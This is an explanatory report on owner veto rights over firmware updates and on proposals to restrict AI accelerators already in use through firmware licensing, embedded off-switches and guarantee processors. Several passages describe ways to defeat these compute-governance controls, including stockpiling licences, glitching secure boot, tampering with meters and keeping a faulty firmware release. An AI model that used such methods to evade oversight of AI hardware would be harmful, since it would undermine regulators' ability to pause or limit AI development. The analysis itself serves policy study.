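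The outages of November 2026 are weaker evidence than they might appear. The Associated Press reported disruptions within about a week of each other at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA), among others. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA's outage to hurried patching after researchers found flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The NSA said only that a classified network had gone down during routine maintenance. Microsoft partly blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun introducing in the summer, but did not say what the fix was for. Apple blamed an internal update, and JPMorgan blamed a software bug.

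Only the NSA's outage has a direct link to security patching, and nobody had forced these organisations to accept another company's firmware. The episode shows that even well-funded technical teams can break their own systems with updates. According to an opinion piece in Observer, they must choose between installing a fix quickly, which may break something, and testing it first, which leaves the security hole open while attackers may already be at work. A rule requiring immediate installation would make that choice for every owner, including those who know their systems better than the manufacturer does.

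### A router, a pacemaker and a printer

The case for forcing an update is strongest for a home router that attackers could recruit into a botnet. The router may work normally while it attacks other people's websites, so its owner has little reason to act. A security fix also usually takes nothing away from the owner. The main danger is a faulty update, which could leave a household without the internet connection it needs to download a fix. The manufacturer could reduce this risk by testing the update on a few routers first and keeping the old firmware as a fallback. It should also wait until the new version has proved reliable before raising the rollback counter.

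One alternative to forcing an update on a vulnerable router is for the internet provider to disconnect it until the owner fixes it. The owner could still refuse the update, but could no longer endanger anyone else online. That seems a reasonable limit on the right to refuse, though it is stricter than the Cyber Resilience Act, which lets a router's owner opt out and stay connected.

A medical device is different because the person at risk is usually the patient. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a firmware update for Abbott pacemakers in about 465,000 American patients. The update fixed a flaw that could have let a nearby attacker change a pacemaker's settings. Patients had to visit a clinic to get it, and the estimated chance that it would disable the pacemaker completely was 0.003%, or about 14 patients if everyone had the update. The agency knew of no patient harmed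 by an attacker, and it advised patients to discuss the update with their doctors.

Refusal was a sensible option for those patients, because the security flaw put very few other people at risk and a failed update could have killed someone who depended on the pacemaker for every heartbeat. Pacemaker patients therefore need a right to refuse. The case is less clear for a networked infusion pump in a hospital, because malware could spread from it to other machines, and a right to postpone may be enough. The hospital should at least be able to finish a patient's treatment before it installs the fix, and it can move the pump to an isolated network in the meantime.

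When a printer update combines a security fix with a block on refilled cartridges, the argument for requiring owners to install it applies only to the fix. A vulnerable printer can give an attacker a way into an office network, but a refilled cartridge does not endanger other people. The manufacturer should have to offer the fix separately, and until it does, the owner has a good reason to refuse both.

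A safety fix can't be separated from a restriction when the restriction is what makes the device safe, as with Google's limit on the Pixel 4a's battery. In such a case, the law can reasonably override the owner's refusal if the danger to other people is serious enough. But the owner, through no fault of their own, still loses something they paid for, so whoever compels the update should offer a repair, a replacement or a refund.

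## Can a chip be built to require its owner's signature?

A chip can be built to reject any firmware that its owner has not signed, even if the manufacturer has signed it. A company that buys AI accelerators has few legal ways to refuse an update, so a check inside the chip could protect the company better than a legal right. Caliptra and OpenTitan both give the owner's keys a role in secure boot, but they divide control differently.

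### Two signatures on one file

CHIPS Alliance requires two signatures on Caliptra's firmware, one from the manufacturer and one from the owner. The chip's fuses can hold a hash of the owner's public keys, as they do for the manufacturer's. If the chip passes that hash to Caliptra at start-up, Caliptra runs the firmware only if the owner's keys in the file match the hash and both signatures are valid. Each signature covers the hash of the file's table of contents, so neither party can swap the firmware after the other has signed.

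Suppose a company has burned the hash of its own keys into the fuses of its accelerators, which run version 7 of the firmware. The manufacturer then writes a version 8 that slows large AI training runs, and the company writes its own version 8 without the restriction.

| Who signed the new firmware | Result | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer and owner | Runs | The owner has accepted the change |
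| Manufacturer only | Refused | The owner has blocked the restriction |
| Owner only | Refused | The manufacturer has blocked the owner's version |
| Neither | Refused | An outsider cannot install firmware |

The chip accepts new firmware only if both parties sign it, so the owner can block an update but cannot replace the firmware alone. Version 7 already has both signatures, so the chip can keep running it until someone raises the rollback counter or revokes a key that signed it.

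An owner can often refuse an update by not installing it. The second signature lets the owner block an unwanted restriction even when someone else, such as a support engineer or an intruder, can install firmware. A running chip that rejects an update keeps its old firmware. The signature does not prevent sabotage, because if an intruder has also overwritten the stored copy of version 7, the chip will fail its next full start-up until someone restores a valid copy.

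The fuses that store the hash of the owner's key are optional. If they are missing or blank, Caliptra still checks for an owner's signature, but at a full start-up it accepts whichever owner key comes with the firmware file. A manufacturer could therefore make its own key pair, sign the firmware as the "owner" and pass the check. CHIPS Alliance also leaves it to each chip's manufacturer to design the check on who may burn fuses after the sale, so a buyer needs to know before purchase whether it can set its own key.

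The owner's signature may also cover less firmware than a buyer expects. In passive mode, Caliptra verifies its own firmware but only measures the rest of the chip's firmware for attestation. The manufacturer could then put a restriction in the accelerator's main firmware, which the owner's signature does not cover. In subsystem mode, introduced with version 2, Caliptra also authorises the other firmware by comparing it with hashes in a signed manifest. A buyer who wants a veto over all the firmware needs this mode and a manifest that must carry the owner's signature.

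### How a resold chip gets new keys

Fuses can't be erased, so storing an owner's key in them makes a chip hard to resell. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* warns that permanent keys effectively tie hardware to one owner unless the hardware goes back to the manufacturer at some expense. OpenTitan avoids this by storing the owner's keys in rewritable memory and changing them only in response to signed commands.

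A draft OpenTitan specification gives each owner three key pairs for managing ownership. The owner key signs a configuration that lists the owner's other keys, including the application keys that sign its firmware. The unlock key allows a change to begin, and the activate key completes it. The keys are separate, so a company can keep the owner key offline and require several people to approve its use, while staff use the activate key for routine work.

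A chip in normal use is locked and accepts no new owner. Suppose a cloud company sells one to a university:

1. The university sends the company its public owner key.
2. The company signs an unlock command that contains this key and a nonce from the chip. After a restart, the chip will accept only the university as its new owner.
3. The university receives the chip and writes its own configuration to it, signed with its owner key.
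4. It installs its own firmware in the spare half of the chip's storage and restarts the chip to test it.
5. If the firmware runs, the university signs an activate command. After one more restart, the chip is locked to the university.

If the new firmware is not valid, the chip starts the old copy and the university can try again. The company could instead unlock the chip for any buyer. They would not need to exchange keys beforehand, but anyone who has the chip could claim it.

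The manufacturer takes no part in these steps. In another version of the design, OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the manufacturer can approve a new owner for an unlocked chip, which helps when a customer returns equipment for resale. The manufacturer still cannot unlock a chip that the current owner has locked.

However, the owner's rights depend on the ROM extension, which checks ownership commands and carries out the transfer, and the manufacturer keeps control of that extension. The manufacturer could sign a new extension that ignored the owner's keys, though it would still have to get that extension onto the chip. The manufacturer can also sell chips with ownership transfer disabled, in which case the extension contains the keys for checking the owner's firmware.

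Unlike a Caliptra owner, an OpenTitan owner can write firmware for the later stages and run it without the manufacturer's signature. But the owner has no veto over the ROM extension.

### When an owner loses the key

Hillier and Zhang of Nvidia wrote a specification for the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware. They argue that requiring each owner to approve the next is too cumbersome for companies with very large fleets. In their scheme, the old owner resets the device to a default state in which it relies on the manufacturer's keys, and the new owner then installs its own keys.

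Owners can choose how long their key lasts. With "volatile" ownership, the device loses the key whenever its power goes off, and other equipment has to supply it again. With "mutable locking", the device keeps the key when the power goes off, and changing it requires a signature made with a second key that the owner holds. CHIPS Alliance is adding both options to Caliptra, in a form that uses up only one fuse bit per change of state.

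An owner who lost the second key could be left with a device that nobody can unlock. Hillier and Zhang therefore give the manufacturer an override key, for use during repairs, that can remove the owner's keys without the owner's permission. Before removing them, the device checks only the manufacturer's signature on a random number. That check doesn't prove that the device is being repaired, so the manufacturer could remove the owner's veto from any device that it, or someone helping it, can send commands to.

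Manufacturers may let owners turn off the override when they lock a device, but the specification does not require them to. Turning it off removes a remedy for cases where someone else installs a key first. An attacker could intercept a server in transit and lock it with their own key, and a malicious cloud customer could do the same to a device that was not already locked. A large company with well-protected keys might reasonably accept that risk. A small neocloud might be better off keeping the override, even though its veto would then depend on the manufacturer not using it.

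### Earlier proposals for owner control

The idea that owners should be able to overrule a device's security checks goes back at least to 2003, when computer companies planned to put chips capable of remote attestation into PCs. Seth Schoen of the EFF responded in *Trusted Computing: Promise and Risk*, concerned that companies could use attestation to refuse service to people who had chosen software the companies disliked.

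Schoen proposed an "owner override", which would let an owner who was physically present at the computer make it send any report the owner chose, even a false one. Malware could not do this remotely, so attestation would still reveal changes that the owner had not made. The owner could still hide deliberate changes.

The industry group behind the chips did not adopt the EFF's proposal. The group's defenders pointed out that a report is of little use to other people if the computer's owner can falsify it. The proposal would also remove the protection that confidential computing gives a cloud customer against the server's owner.

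PC owners gained some control over keys. Microsoft's certification rules for Windows 8, released in 2012, required most PCs to let a physically present user change the Secure Boot keys or turn Secure Boot off. The rules prohibited both on devices with ARM processors, which were mostly tablets. For Windows 10, Microsoft let PC manufacturers decide whether users could turn Secure Boot off. An owner who replaces the Platform Key can choose which boot loaders the PC accepts, but updates to the PC's firmware usually still need the manufacturer's signature.

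The Free Software Foundation tried to secure a broader right through copyright. It was responding to TiVo, a maker of video recorders that ran Linux but rejected any version TiVo had not signed. In June 2007 the foundation published version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), a widely used free-software licence. A company that sells a consumer product containing software under this version must give buyers whatever they need to install and run a modified copy, including any necessary keys. The company can comply by letting buyers add their own keys instead of publishing its private key.

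The rule has large gaps. It does not apply if nobody, including the manufacturer, can install modified software on the product. It covers only products normally used for personal or household purposes or built into homes, so it would not cover a data-centre accelerator. It also binds a manufacturer only if the firmware contains code licensed under version 3. Linux stayed on version 2, partly because its creator, Linus Torvalds, objected to the rule.

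### Fraud, cheating and stolen devices

Owners who can change firmware can use it to deceive other people. A car dealer could make a dashboard show a lower mileage, and a taxi driver could make a meter overcharge. This is a good reason not to let the owners of such devices install whatever they like, although inspections and physical seals can catch some of the fraud. It is a much weaker reason to deny them a veto over updates, because an owner with only a veto can run only firmware that the manufacturer has also signed. The remaining danger is that a dishonest owner will keep an old version with a known flaw. A buyer or inspector could guard against that by asking for an attestation report.

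Cheating in online games raises a similar problem. If a console's owner could falsify its reports, a modified console could pass as a genuine one and give its owner an unfair advantage. Game companies can detect only some cheating from how people play. If the owner can only veto updates, they cannot modify the console, and the company can still exclude players whose firmware is out of date. Sony put pressure on PlayStation owners in the same way, so this answer to cheating also makes it harder for honest owners to refuse an update.

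Theft is a fairly weak objection to requiring the owner's signature, because the victim has every reason to sign firmware from the manufacturer that disables the stolen device. A locked OpenTitan chip also will not accept the thief as its new owner. The thief could still run the existing firmware offline, but they could do that even if the manufacturer alone controlled updates. A second-hand buyer should make sure the seller completes the ownership transfer, because a chip still locked to someone else may never accept the buyer's firmware.

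The hardest case is a dangerous owner, who could use a veto to block a restriction that a government wanted for public safety, just as other owners could block one that serves only the manufacturer's sales. A court could order a known company to sign but could do little about a smuggler in another country, so a government that expects to restrict smuggled chips has a reason to oppose owner signatures.

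### What a veto does not prevent

An owner's veto applies only to new firmware. It would not have helped HP's customers in 2016 whose printers already contained the cartridge block when they bought them. An owner can also approve a restriction without knowing it. Caliptra's firmware is open source, but the manufacturer may keep the rest of the chip's firmware secret. An owner who cannot inspect an update has to rely on the manufacturer's description of it.

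An owner's veto over firmware updates does not stop a licence from expiring. Under offline licensing, a chip computes only while it holds an unexpired signed licence, so the owner has no new firmware to refuse, as with Canon's ink subscription. A manufacturer can also pressure the owner into giving a valid signature by revoking an attestation certificate or withholding technical support until the owner signs.

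Cloud customers do not hold the owner's key. If a laboratory rents accelerators from a neocloud, the neocloud decides whether to approve an update, and the laboratory may learn of the update only when its software slows down. Hillier and Zhang suggest that the customer could hold the key that approves firmware while the owner keeps the key that controls the lock. The owner could still take the machine back under this arrangement, which they describe as still under discussion.

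CHIPS Alliance (2026) describes a related proposal that would let data-centre operators and their customers install their own identity certificates on hardware. These certificates would help a customer recognise a particular machine but would not give the customer any control over its firmware.

### Which AI accelerators use these designs?

No manufacturer appears to have publicly confirmed that an AI accelerator now on sale requires its owner's signature. There is also no public information on whether any buyers have set owner keys.

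AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra in 2022, and a CHIPS Alliance presentation lists GPUs among Caliptra's intended uses. CHIPS Alliance (2025) lists commitments to use it in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and in AMD's server products, and *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post (Bryankel, 2025), mentions "broad adoption", but neither names an accelerator. When Google or Microsoft designs chips for its own data centres, the manufacturer and the owner are in effect the same company, so a second signature would not give an independent party a veto.

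Nvidia helped to found Caliptra, and its engineers wrote the Open Compute Project's specification, but its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs use Nvidia's own root of trust. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how it works. The driver sends the GPU's security processor the firmware's location, a hash, a public key and a signature. The processor checks the signature and starts the firmware, which verifies and loads the next stage. The sequence includes no owner's signature. The document is a simplified guide for driver developers, so it does not rule out such an option, but a buyer would be unwise to assume that one exists.

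AMD (2026) lists secure boot among the features of its new MI400 accelerators but does not mention Caliptra or owner keys. The confirmed uses of OpenTitan and Caliptra are in other kinds of products. lowRISC, a non-profit that helps develop OpenTitan, reports that OpenTitan chips now ship in Chromebooks. Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in a security chip for servers.

A company that owned accelerators with Caliptra could check them itself, because Caliptra's attestation certificates cover the owner's key and whether its hash is in the fuses. Asking the manufacturer before ordering would be better, because the manufacturer cannot add the owner's signature check to a chip's read-only memory later.

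## Could a firmware update restrict AI chips already in use?

A manufacturer could probably write firmware that stops an AI accelerator from working unless a regulator keeps renewing its licence. Nvidia's H100 appears to have the security features this would need, and no manufacturer has said that its accelerators require the owner's signature on new firmware. But a chip already sold keeps running its old firmware until someone installs the new version, and most owners would have little reason to do so.

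*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) set out the first detailed plan. It uses offline licensing, in which a chip needs no network connection but computes only while it holds a valid signed licence. The plan was meant to support the US export controls introduced in October 2022, which restrict who can buy advanced AI chips but don't affect a chip once it has been smuggled.

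The idea came from two reports published in January 2024. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed "operating licenses" that a chip would have to renew periodically with its manufacturer or a regulator, and suggested that firmware updates could bring early versions to exported chips. The other report, by Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, examined ways to measure how much a chip is used. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the RAND report noted that the H100 already has counters for its calculations, memory accesses and power use, and that a licence could cap them. Both reports covered a range of mechanisms, whereas Petrie worked out the simplest form of one.

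### What the firmware would check

In Petrie's design, a licence is a small file that lists the chip it is for, a licence number, and how many clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock) it allows. The regulator signs the file with its private key. The matching public key is in the firmware, where the manufacturer's signature protects it from changes.

After secure boot, the chip would do the following:

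1. It looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is reasonable (a negative number would fail), and that the regulator's signature is valid.
3. If no licence passes, it reports an error and refuses to compute.
4. If one passes, it records the licence number as used, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally.
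5. The meter counts down as the clock ticks. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The chip's identity stops an owner from copying one licence to thousands of chips, and the licence number stops them from using the same licence twice. The meter runs the same way whatever the chip is computing, so a weather forecast uses up a licence just as an AI training run does. This makes the firmware simpler to write, but the regulator must either allow all work on a chip or stop all of it.

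The owner of a chip with no network connection could collect its identity number, email it to the regulator and load the licence by hand. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents offline licensing as a "pause button" for AI development, because a regulator could halt work done on chips already in use by refusing to renew their licences.

The regulator would depend on the manufacturer, which could replace the regulator's public key or remove the licence check by signing another firmware version. Petrie argues that manufacturers should not decide who gets a licence, because they have a conflict of interest, but they could distribute licences the regulator has signed.

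### How long would a licence last?

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. At 1.7 GHz, roughly the clock speed of an H100, the licence would last 10¹⁵ / (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or about 6.8 days. Running the chip at half speed would double that time but not the number of cycles.

Short licences let a regulator stop a chip sooner, but the chip has to record every licence it has used. If it kept this record in ordinary flash memory, an owner could copy the memory before using a licence, then restore the copy afterwards to reuse the licence. Petrie therefore suggests recording used licences in spare fuses, which nobody can reset. He guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of these.

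Suppose a chip has 100 spare fuses, burns one for each licence and has to last five years. Each licence must then last 1,825 / 100 ≈ 18 days, which is about 2.7 × 10¹⁵ cycles. With only 20 spare fuses, each licence would have to last three months.

Restarts make the shortage worse, because the chip loses the rest of its allowance whenever its power goes off. It then needs a new licence, so 100 fuses would also limit it to 100 power cuts in its lifetime. A chip that lost power once a week would use them up in less than two years. Public documents do not show how many spare fuses an H100 has, so it is unclear whether this version would be practical in a data centre.

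In Petrie's alternative, the chip generates a random number when it starts, and the regulator signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The chip needs no record of old licences, which saves fuses, but the owner has to contact the regulator after every restart. If a large data centre lost power while the regulator's system was down, none of the centre's chips could resume work.

### What have engineers built since 2024?

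Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version about six. More than two years later, there is no public sign of either. In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware and classed on-chip metering, off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

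Outside researchers cannot test a restrictive firmware update on a real H100, which runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. In a Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) instead used two open GPU designs and added a circuit that disables or slows the GPU when it receives an authenticated 64-byte message from an outside monitor. The circuit accepted genuine messages and rejected repeated ones. Checking a message took about 1,376 clock cycles, less than a millionth of a second at 1.7 GHz.

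Forzani's switch acts only when a message arrives, so an owner who can block messages to the chip can keep it running. With offline licensing, the chip stops if it receives nothing, so only a licence is likely to work for chips in unknown places with no connection.

A regulator might prefer to slow a chip down rather than stop it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) simulated this on an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre GPU, by restricting its L2 cache, a store of recently used data shared across the chip. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size reduced performance by up to 80% on the calculations a language model uses to process a prompt, but had almost no effect on those it uses to generate a reply. Making the cache eight times slower to respond had roughly the reverse pattern, mainly slowing the calculations for the reply. A restriction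 could therefore affect some kinds of work more than others, which Petrie's meter cannot do. This kind of restriction would need extra circuits, so a firmware update could not add it to existing chips.

Some working systems restrict only certain uses of a chip. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, helped build a demonstration in which one organisation lends a confidential AI model to another. The lender can see how much computing the borrower does and can shut the model down. The borrower's chips could still run other models.

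*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites Intel On Demand as a commercial precedent. Intel sells some server processors with features that customers can activate later by buying a licence. This shows that a chip can enforce licences in ordinary commercial use, but Intel's customers gain features by installing one. Under Petrie's scheme, the owner of a working accelerator would have to install firmware that stops them from using it without permission.

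### Why would an owner install it?

Owners of chips already in use would have to install the licensing firmware and also raise the rollback counter, which stops a chip from running older firmware. Suppose version 7 has no licence check and version 8 adds one. If the counter stayed at 7, an owner could install version 8, show it to an inspector and then reinstall version 7. Petrie wants owners to prove through remote attestation that they have raised the counter. Nvidia's published attestation fields do not include the counter, so Nvidia would probably have to add a field for it.

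Some owners might install the firmware without meaning to. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia usually includes firmware for one of the GPU's internal processors in its driver releases, and owners often update drivers to run newer software. If Nvidia put the licence check in that firmware and had it raise a counter on first run to block older versions, a routine driver update could leave an owner unable to go back. But owners who heard in time could keep their old driver, and the others would have good reason to distrust every later release, including those with security fixes.

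Petrie names three ways to persuade or force owners. A government could compel the update by law, if it has the power to. It could make the update a condition for keeping "presumption of approval" status, which makes it easier to get permission to buy more chips. The manufacturer could also require the update for warranty cover. How well these work depends on who has the chips:

| Inducement | Cooperative cloud company | Smuggler | State with isolated chips |
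|---|---|---|---|
| Legal compulsion | Strong, because the company has a known address and assets | Weak unless investigators find the chips | None from a foreign government |
| Future purchases | Strong, because it needs newer chips | Weak, because another front company can buy them | Some, if the state still expects to be allowed to buy |
| Warranty | Useful, but it may be able to replace failed chips itself | None, because a claim could expose the smuggling | None if it already manages without support |

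A cloud company would probably comply, but it would have practical objections. With 100,000 accelerators and licences lasting 6.8 days, it would need about 5.4 million licences a year. Petrie expects companies to automate most of this work. A large training run uses thousands of chips that depend on one another's results, so one missing licence could interrupt the whole run. The company would therefore want each chip to hold several licences in reserve.

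A cloud company asked to install the update would want its competitors to face the same rule. If the update were voluntary, a specialized AI cloud provider could decline it and advertise chips that no regulator can switch off. A legal requirement for every company would remove that advantage at home, although customers could still move their work to providers abroad.

The update does much more against future smuggling than against past smuggling. A chip smuggled before the update still has version 7 and needs no licence. If the lawful owner had installed version 8 and raised the counter before the chip was smuggled, the smuggler would need a steady supply of licences, obtained through false applications or an accomplice at the original company. An inspector who found chips missing could have the regulator stop issuing licences for them.

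A state that has cut its chips off from the network can leave the old firmware in place. Licensing would still work offline, since licences can be delivered on a memory stick, but the state has to agree to install the firmware first. It might agree in exchange for access to newer chips. CNAS recommends that the US government promise chip companies better access to export markets if they add security features, and Petrie suggests that licensing could let manufacturers sell to customers whom export controls now exclude.

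Those offers suit new chips best, because a manufacturer can ship them with version 8 installed and the counter already raised. An exporting government could reach old chips by making each new sale conditional on proof that the buyer had updated a certain number of chips it already owned. However, the government could not be sure that the buyer had declared all of them.

The inducements work best on companies that already obey the law, and a regulator could order those companies to switch off their machines without special firmware. Licensing would still help if a company pretended to comply, if an employee ran unauthorised work, or if someone stole the chips. In an emergency, a regulator could also stop many data centres by issuing no more licences, without sending inspectors to each one. These benefits fall well short of control over every chip already in use.

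### Stockpiles and physical tampering

An owner who had installed the firmware might still try to get around it, most simply by saving licences. Petrie's licences have no expiry date, because they count clock cycles, and a chip uses none while it is switched off. An owner with ten unused licences of 6.8 days each could run a chip for 68 days after the regulator stopped approving new ones, and could wait years before doing so.

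To limit stockpiling, Petrie proposes that the regulator issue more licences only after an attestation report shows that the chip has used its earlier ones. The owner could then save only as many as the regulator issued in advance. A regulator that issued one at a time could stop chips within a week, but would risk interrupting honest owners whenever a delivery was late. Issuing a month's supply would avoid most interruptions, but stopping chips in an emergency could then take a month.

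An owner could also attack the hardware, for example by tampering with the signals that drive the meter so that it counts too slowly. The chip could compare several meters and cancel the remaining allowance if they disagreed. An honest owner with a faulty chip could also lose their allowance this way, so the regulator would need a quick way to replace lost licences.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that glitching could defeat secure boot. An attacker who disturbs the voltage at the moment of the signature check may get an unprotected chip to run firmware with no licence check. A firmware update can do little about hardware weaknesses, so chips already in use would have to rely mainly on the protections they came with. Inspectors could look for signs of tampering where they had access, and manufacturers could add tamper-evident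 packaging to new chips.

Petrie's main reply is that training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips, so an attack that needs expensive equipment and careful work on each chip might unlock ten of them without making much difference. This argument is fairly convincing if the attacker is a small smuggling ring, but weaker if it is a state, which could set up a laboratory to modify chips in bulk. CNAS warns that commercial security features are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

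Stealing the regulator's private key would be worse than any of these attacks, because the thief could make licences for every chip. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators to make this harder.

### When the manufacturer signs a mistake

A single faulty release could undo the restriction without any tampering. Suppose version 8 checks for a licence, version 9 leaves out the check by mistake, and version 10 restores it. A chip with its counter at 8 will accept version 9 indefinitely, because the manufacturer signed that version and its number is high enough.

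Petrie proposes testing each version thoroughly before release and, if a flaw gets through, having owners install a corrected version and raise the counter. In this example, a counter at 10 would block version 9. The regulator could refuse licences to any chip that had not reported a counter of 10, but a chip running version 9 would not need licences. An owner who wanted to escape the restrictions would keep version 9, and the regulator would again have to persuade owners to install an update they did not want.

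Nvidia made a mistake of this kind in 2021. Its gaming GPUs had become scarce for gamers because people were buying them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), Nvidia announced that the new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. The card went on sale on 25 February with the limiter in place.

Nvidia avoided the problem of consent by not restricting cards it had already sold. PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* quotes the company's statement and considers the decision fair, since some people had bought cards specifically for mining. It also suggests that Nvidia might otherwise have faced legal trouble.

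The limiter depended on a secure exchange between the driver, the chip and the card's start-up firmware, according to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*. Every driver for the RTX 3060 included it, so at first owners had no unrestricted version to go back to. In March, Nvidia released a test driver, version 470.05, that let many of the cards mine at full speed. TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?* quotes Nvidia spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo as saying that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development".

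Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people already had copies. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, pointed out that the cards accepted the driver because it carried a genuine Nvidia signature, and that it had no expiry date, so miners could probably use it indefinitely. The damage was limited because the driver ran only on Windows, while large mining operations preferred Linux, and because some other checks, such as one on the width of the card's connection to the computer, still worked.

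Nvidia later restored the limiter with driver 466.27, which it said was "required for products shipped starting mid-May", according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. This prevented new cards from bypassing the limiter, but someone who already had an older card and a copy of 470.05 could ignore the new driver.

The limiter lasted about another year. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*, the mining company NiceHash released software in 2022 that fully bypassed the limiter on at least one model, the RTX 3080 Ti, without owners having to open the card. The software raised the mining rate from 85–88 million calculations a second to 117 million.

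Petrie's design would be harder to bypass in one respect, because the licensing firmware stops all work when the meter runs out. Nvidia's limiter had to detect mining, which gave software authors something to work around. Petrie's design would also have a rollback counter to block a faulty release on chips whose owners cooperate. But the motive to defeat it would be stronger. An unrestricted RTX 3060 made about $5 a day from mining, according to Smith, and a data-centre accelerator can earn several times as much.

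### Thousands of off-switches in each chip

Firmware licensing has one meter and one main check, so an attacker has to defeat only a few parts of the chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each new accelerator. Each block controls a simple operation the chip needs, such as addition or routing data, and disables that operation when the block's licence runs out. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

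Each block's allowance is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random 128-bit number, the owner passes it to the regulator, and the regulator signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature, adds to its allowance, and reduces the allowance as the chip works. Thieves have to unplug a chip to move it, so it would arrive with no allowance, and earlier licences would not match the new random numbers. Under the 2024 design that uses stored licences, unused licences could travel with the chip.

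A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. But the chip would have to output more data. At 16 bytes for each random number, 10,000 blocks would produce 160 kilobytes whenever they all needed new licences. Owners of isolated data centres might worry that some of this output could carry their secrets.

The manufacturer would build the regulator's public keys into the circuits, which protects them from tampering but also prevents anyone from replacing them if an attacker breaks the signature method. Petrie would therefore give some blocks different methods, including one that uses no cryptography. In that method, the block and the regulator both store the same 10,000 secret bits, and each licence has to supply 50 of them, which the block picks at random. An attacker who had recorded 100 licences would know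 at most half of the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50, which could take up to 2²⁵ (about 34 million) attempts. If the block allowed one attempt a second, trying them all would take about a year.

Flaws in the blocks could also stop a legitimate owner's chip from working, and a firmware update could not repair them. Ansari also objects that the blocks are spread across the chip with no single tamper-proof barrier around them. Petrie relies instead on the number of blocks, since an attacker would have to make thousands of precise changes to each chip. Nobody has tested this on a real accelerator.

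### A processor that checks the rules

Off-switches can only allow or refuse work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by the British government research agency ARIA, describes a more ambitious system called flexHEG. A separate "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and everything connected to it, and a tamper-proof enclosure would surround both the processor and the chip. Breaking into the enclosure would erase the secret keys inside and could also disable the chip permanently.

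The guarantee processor could monitor the data going in and out of the chip, so it could apply detailed rules. For example, it might require a licence only for training runs above a certain size. It could also prove that a company had stayed under a limit without revealing how the company trained its model. The owner alone could set the rules, or a group of states could set them and require every member to approve changes.

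FlexHEG would greatly reduce the owner's power to refuse updates. The guarantee processor could, for example, require new firmware every three months and block the chip if the owner did not install it. The deadline would also limit the damage from a faulty release, provided the release still enforced it. But owners would be accepting rules that other people could change long after the sale. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that such a global system could be abused, and argue that requiring several major states to approve each rule would reduce the danger.

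The design has technical problems too. Ansari notes that relying on one guarantee processor creates a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much the chip would slow down if that processor handled all its traffic. The processor also cannot determine how people will use a result, since a search for security holes looks much the same whether the person running it wants to repair them or exploit them.

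Some of this could be added to existing servers. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network card with one that contains a guarantee processor, which other companies might be able to make without much help from Nvidia. The owner would have to let someone open the servers and fit the parts, so this needs at least as much cooperation as a firmware update. An attacker could also separate an added part from the chip more easily than one built into it.

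### How long would it take to replace the chips?

Restrictions built into new chips do not need the consent of people who own old ones, but they become effective only as new chips replace the old. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need 1 to 4 years to add the hardware to all leading designs. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, they estimate that the older generation would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for developing the most advanced AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if manufacturers began work in December 2026, the transition would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034.

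The CNAS figures are similar. CNAS estimated 18 months to 4 years for development, and Ansari reports a further 4 years for the chips to become widespread, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. There was no working prototype in April 2026, so that date now looks very unlikely.

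Both estimates assume that companies keep buying much larger numbers of new chips. If purchases slowed, the old ones would remain a significant share of the world's computing power for longer. They would also keep working after they were no longer competitive. Better algorithms let developers train a model of a given ability with less computing power, so a collection of old, unrestricted chips could produce a more capable model in 2032 than it can today.

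Petrie proposed firmware licensing to cover part of this gap. The licences would have the same format as those for later hardware, so a regulator could start with firmware and keep the same approval process when better-protected chips arrived. He thought the firmware could be ready within a year, several years before new hardware could displace the old. Chips whose owners refused the firmware would stay unrestricted until they wore out or became too slow to matter.

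## What control over sold AI chips exists today?

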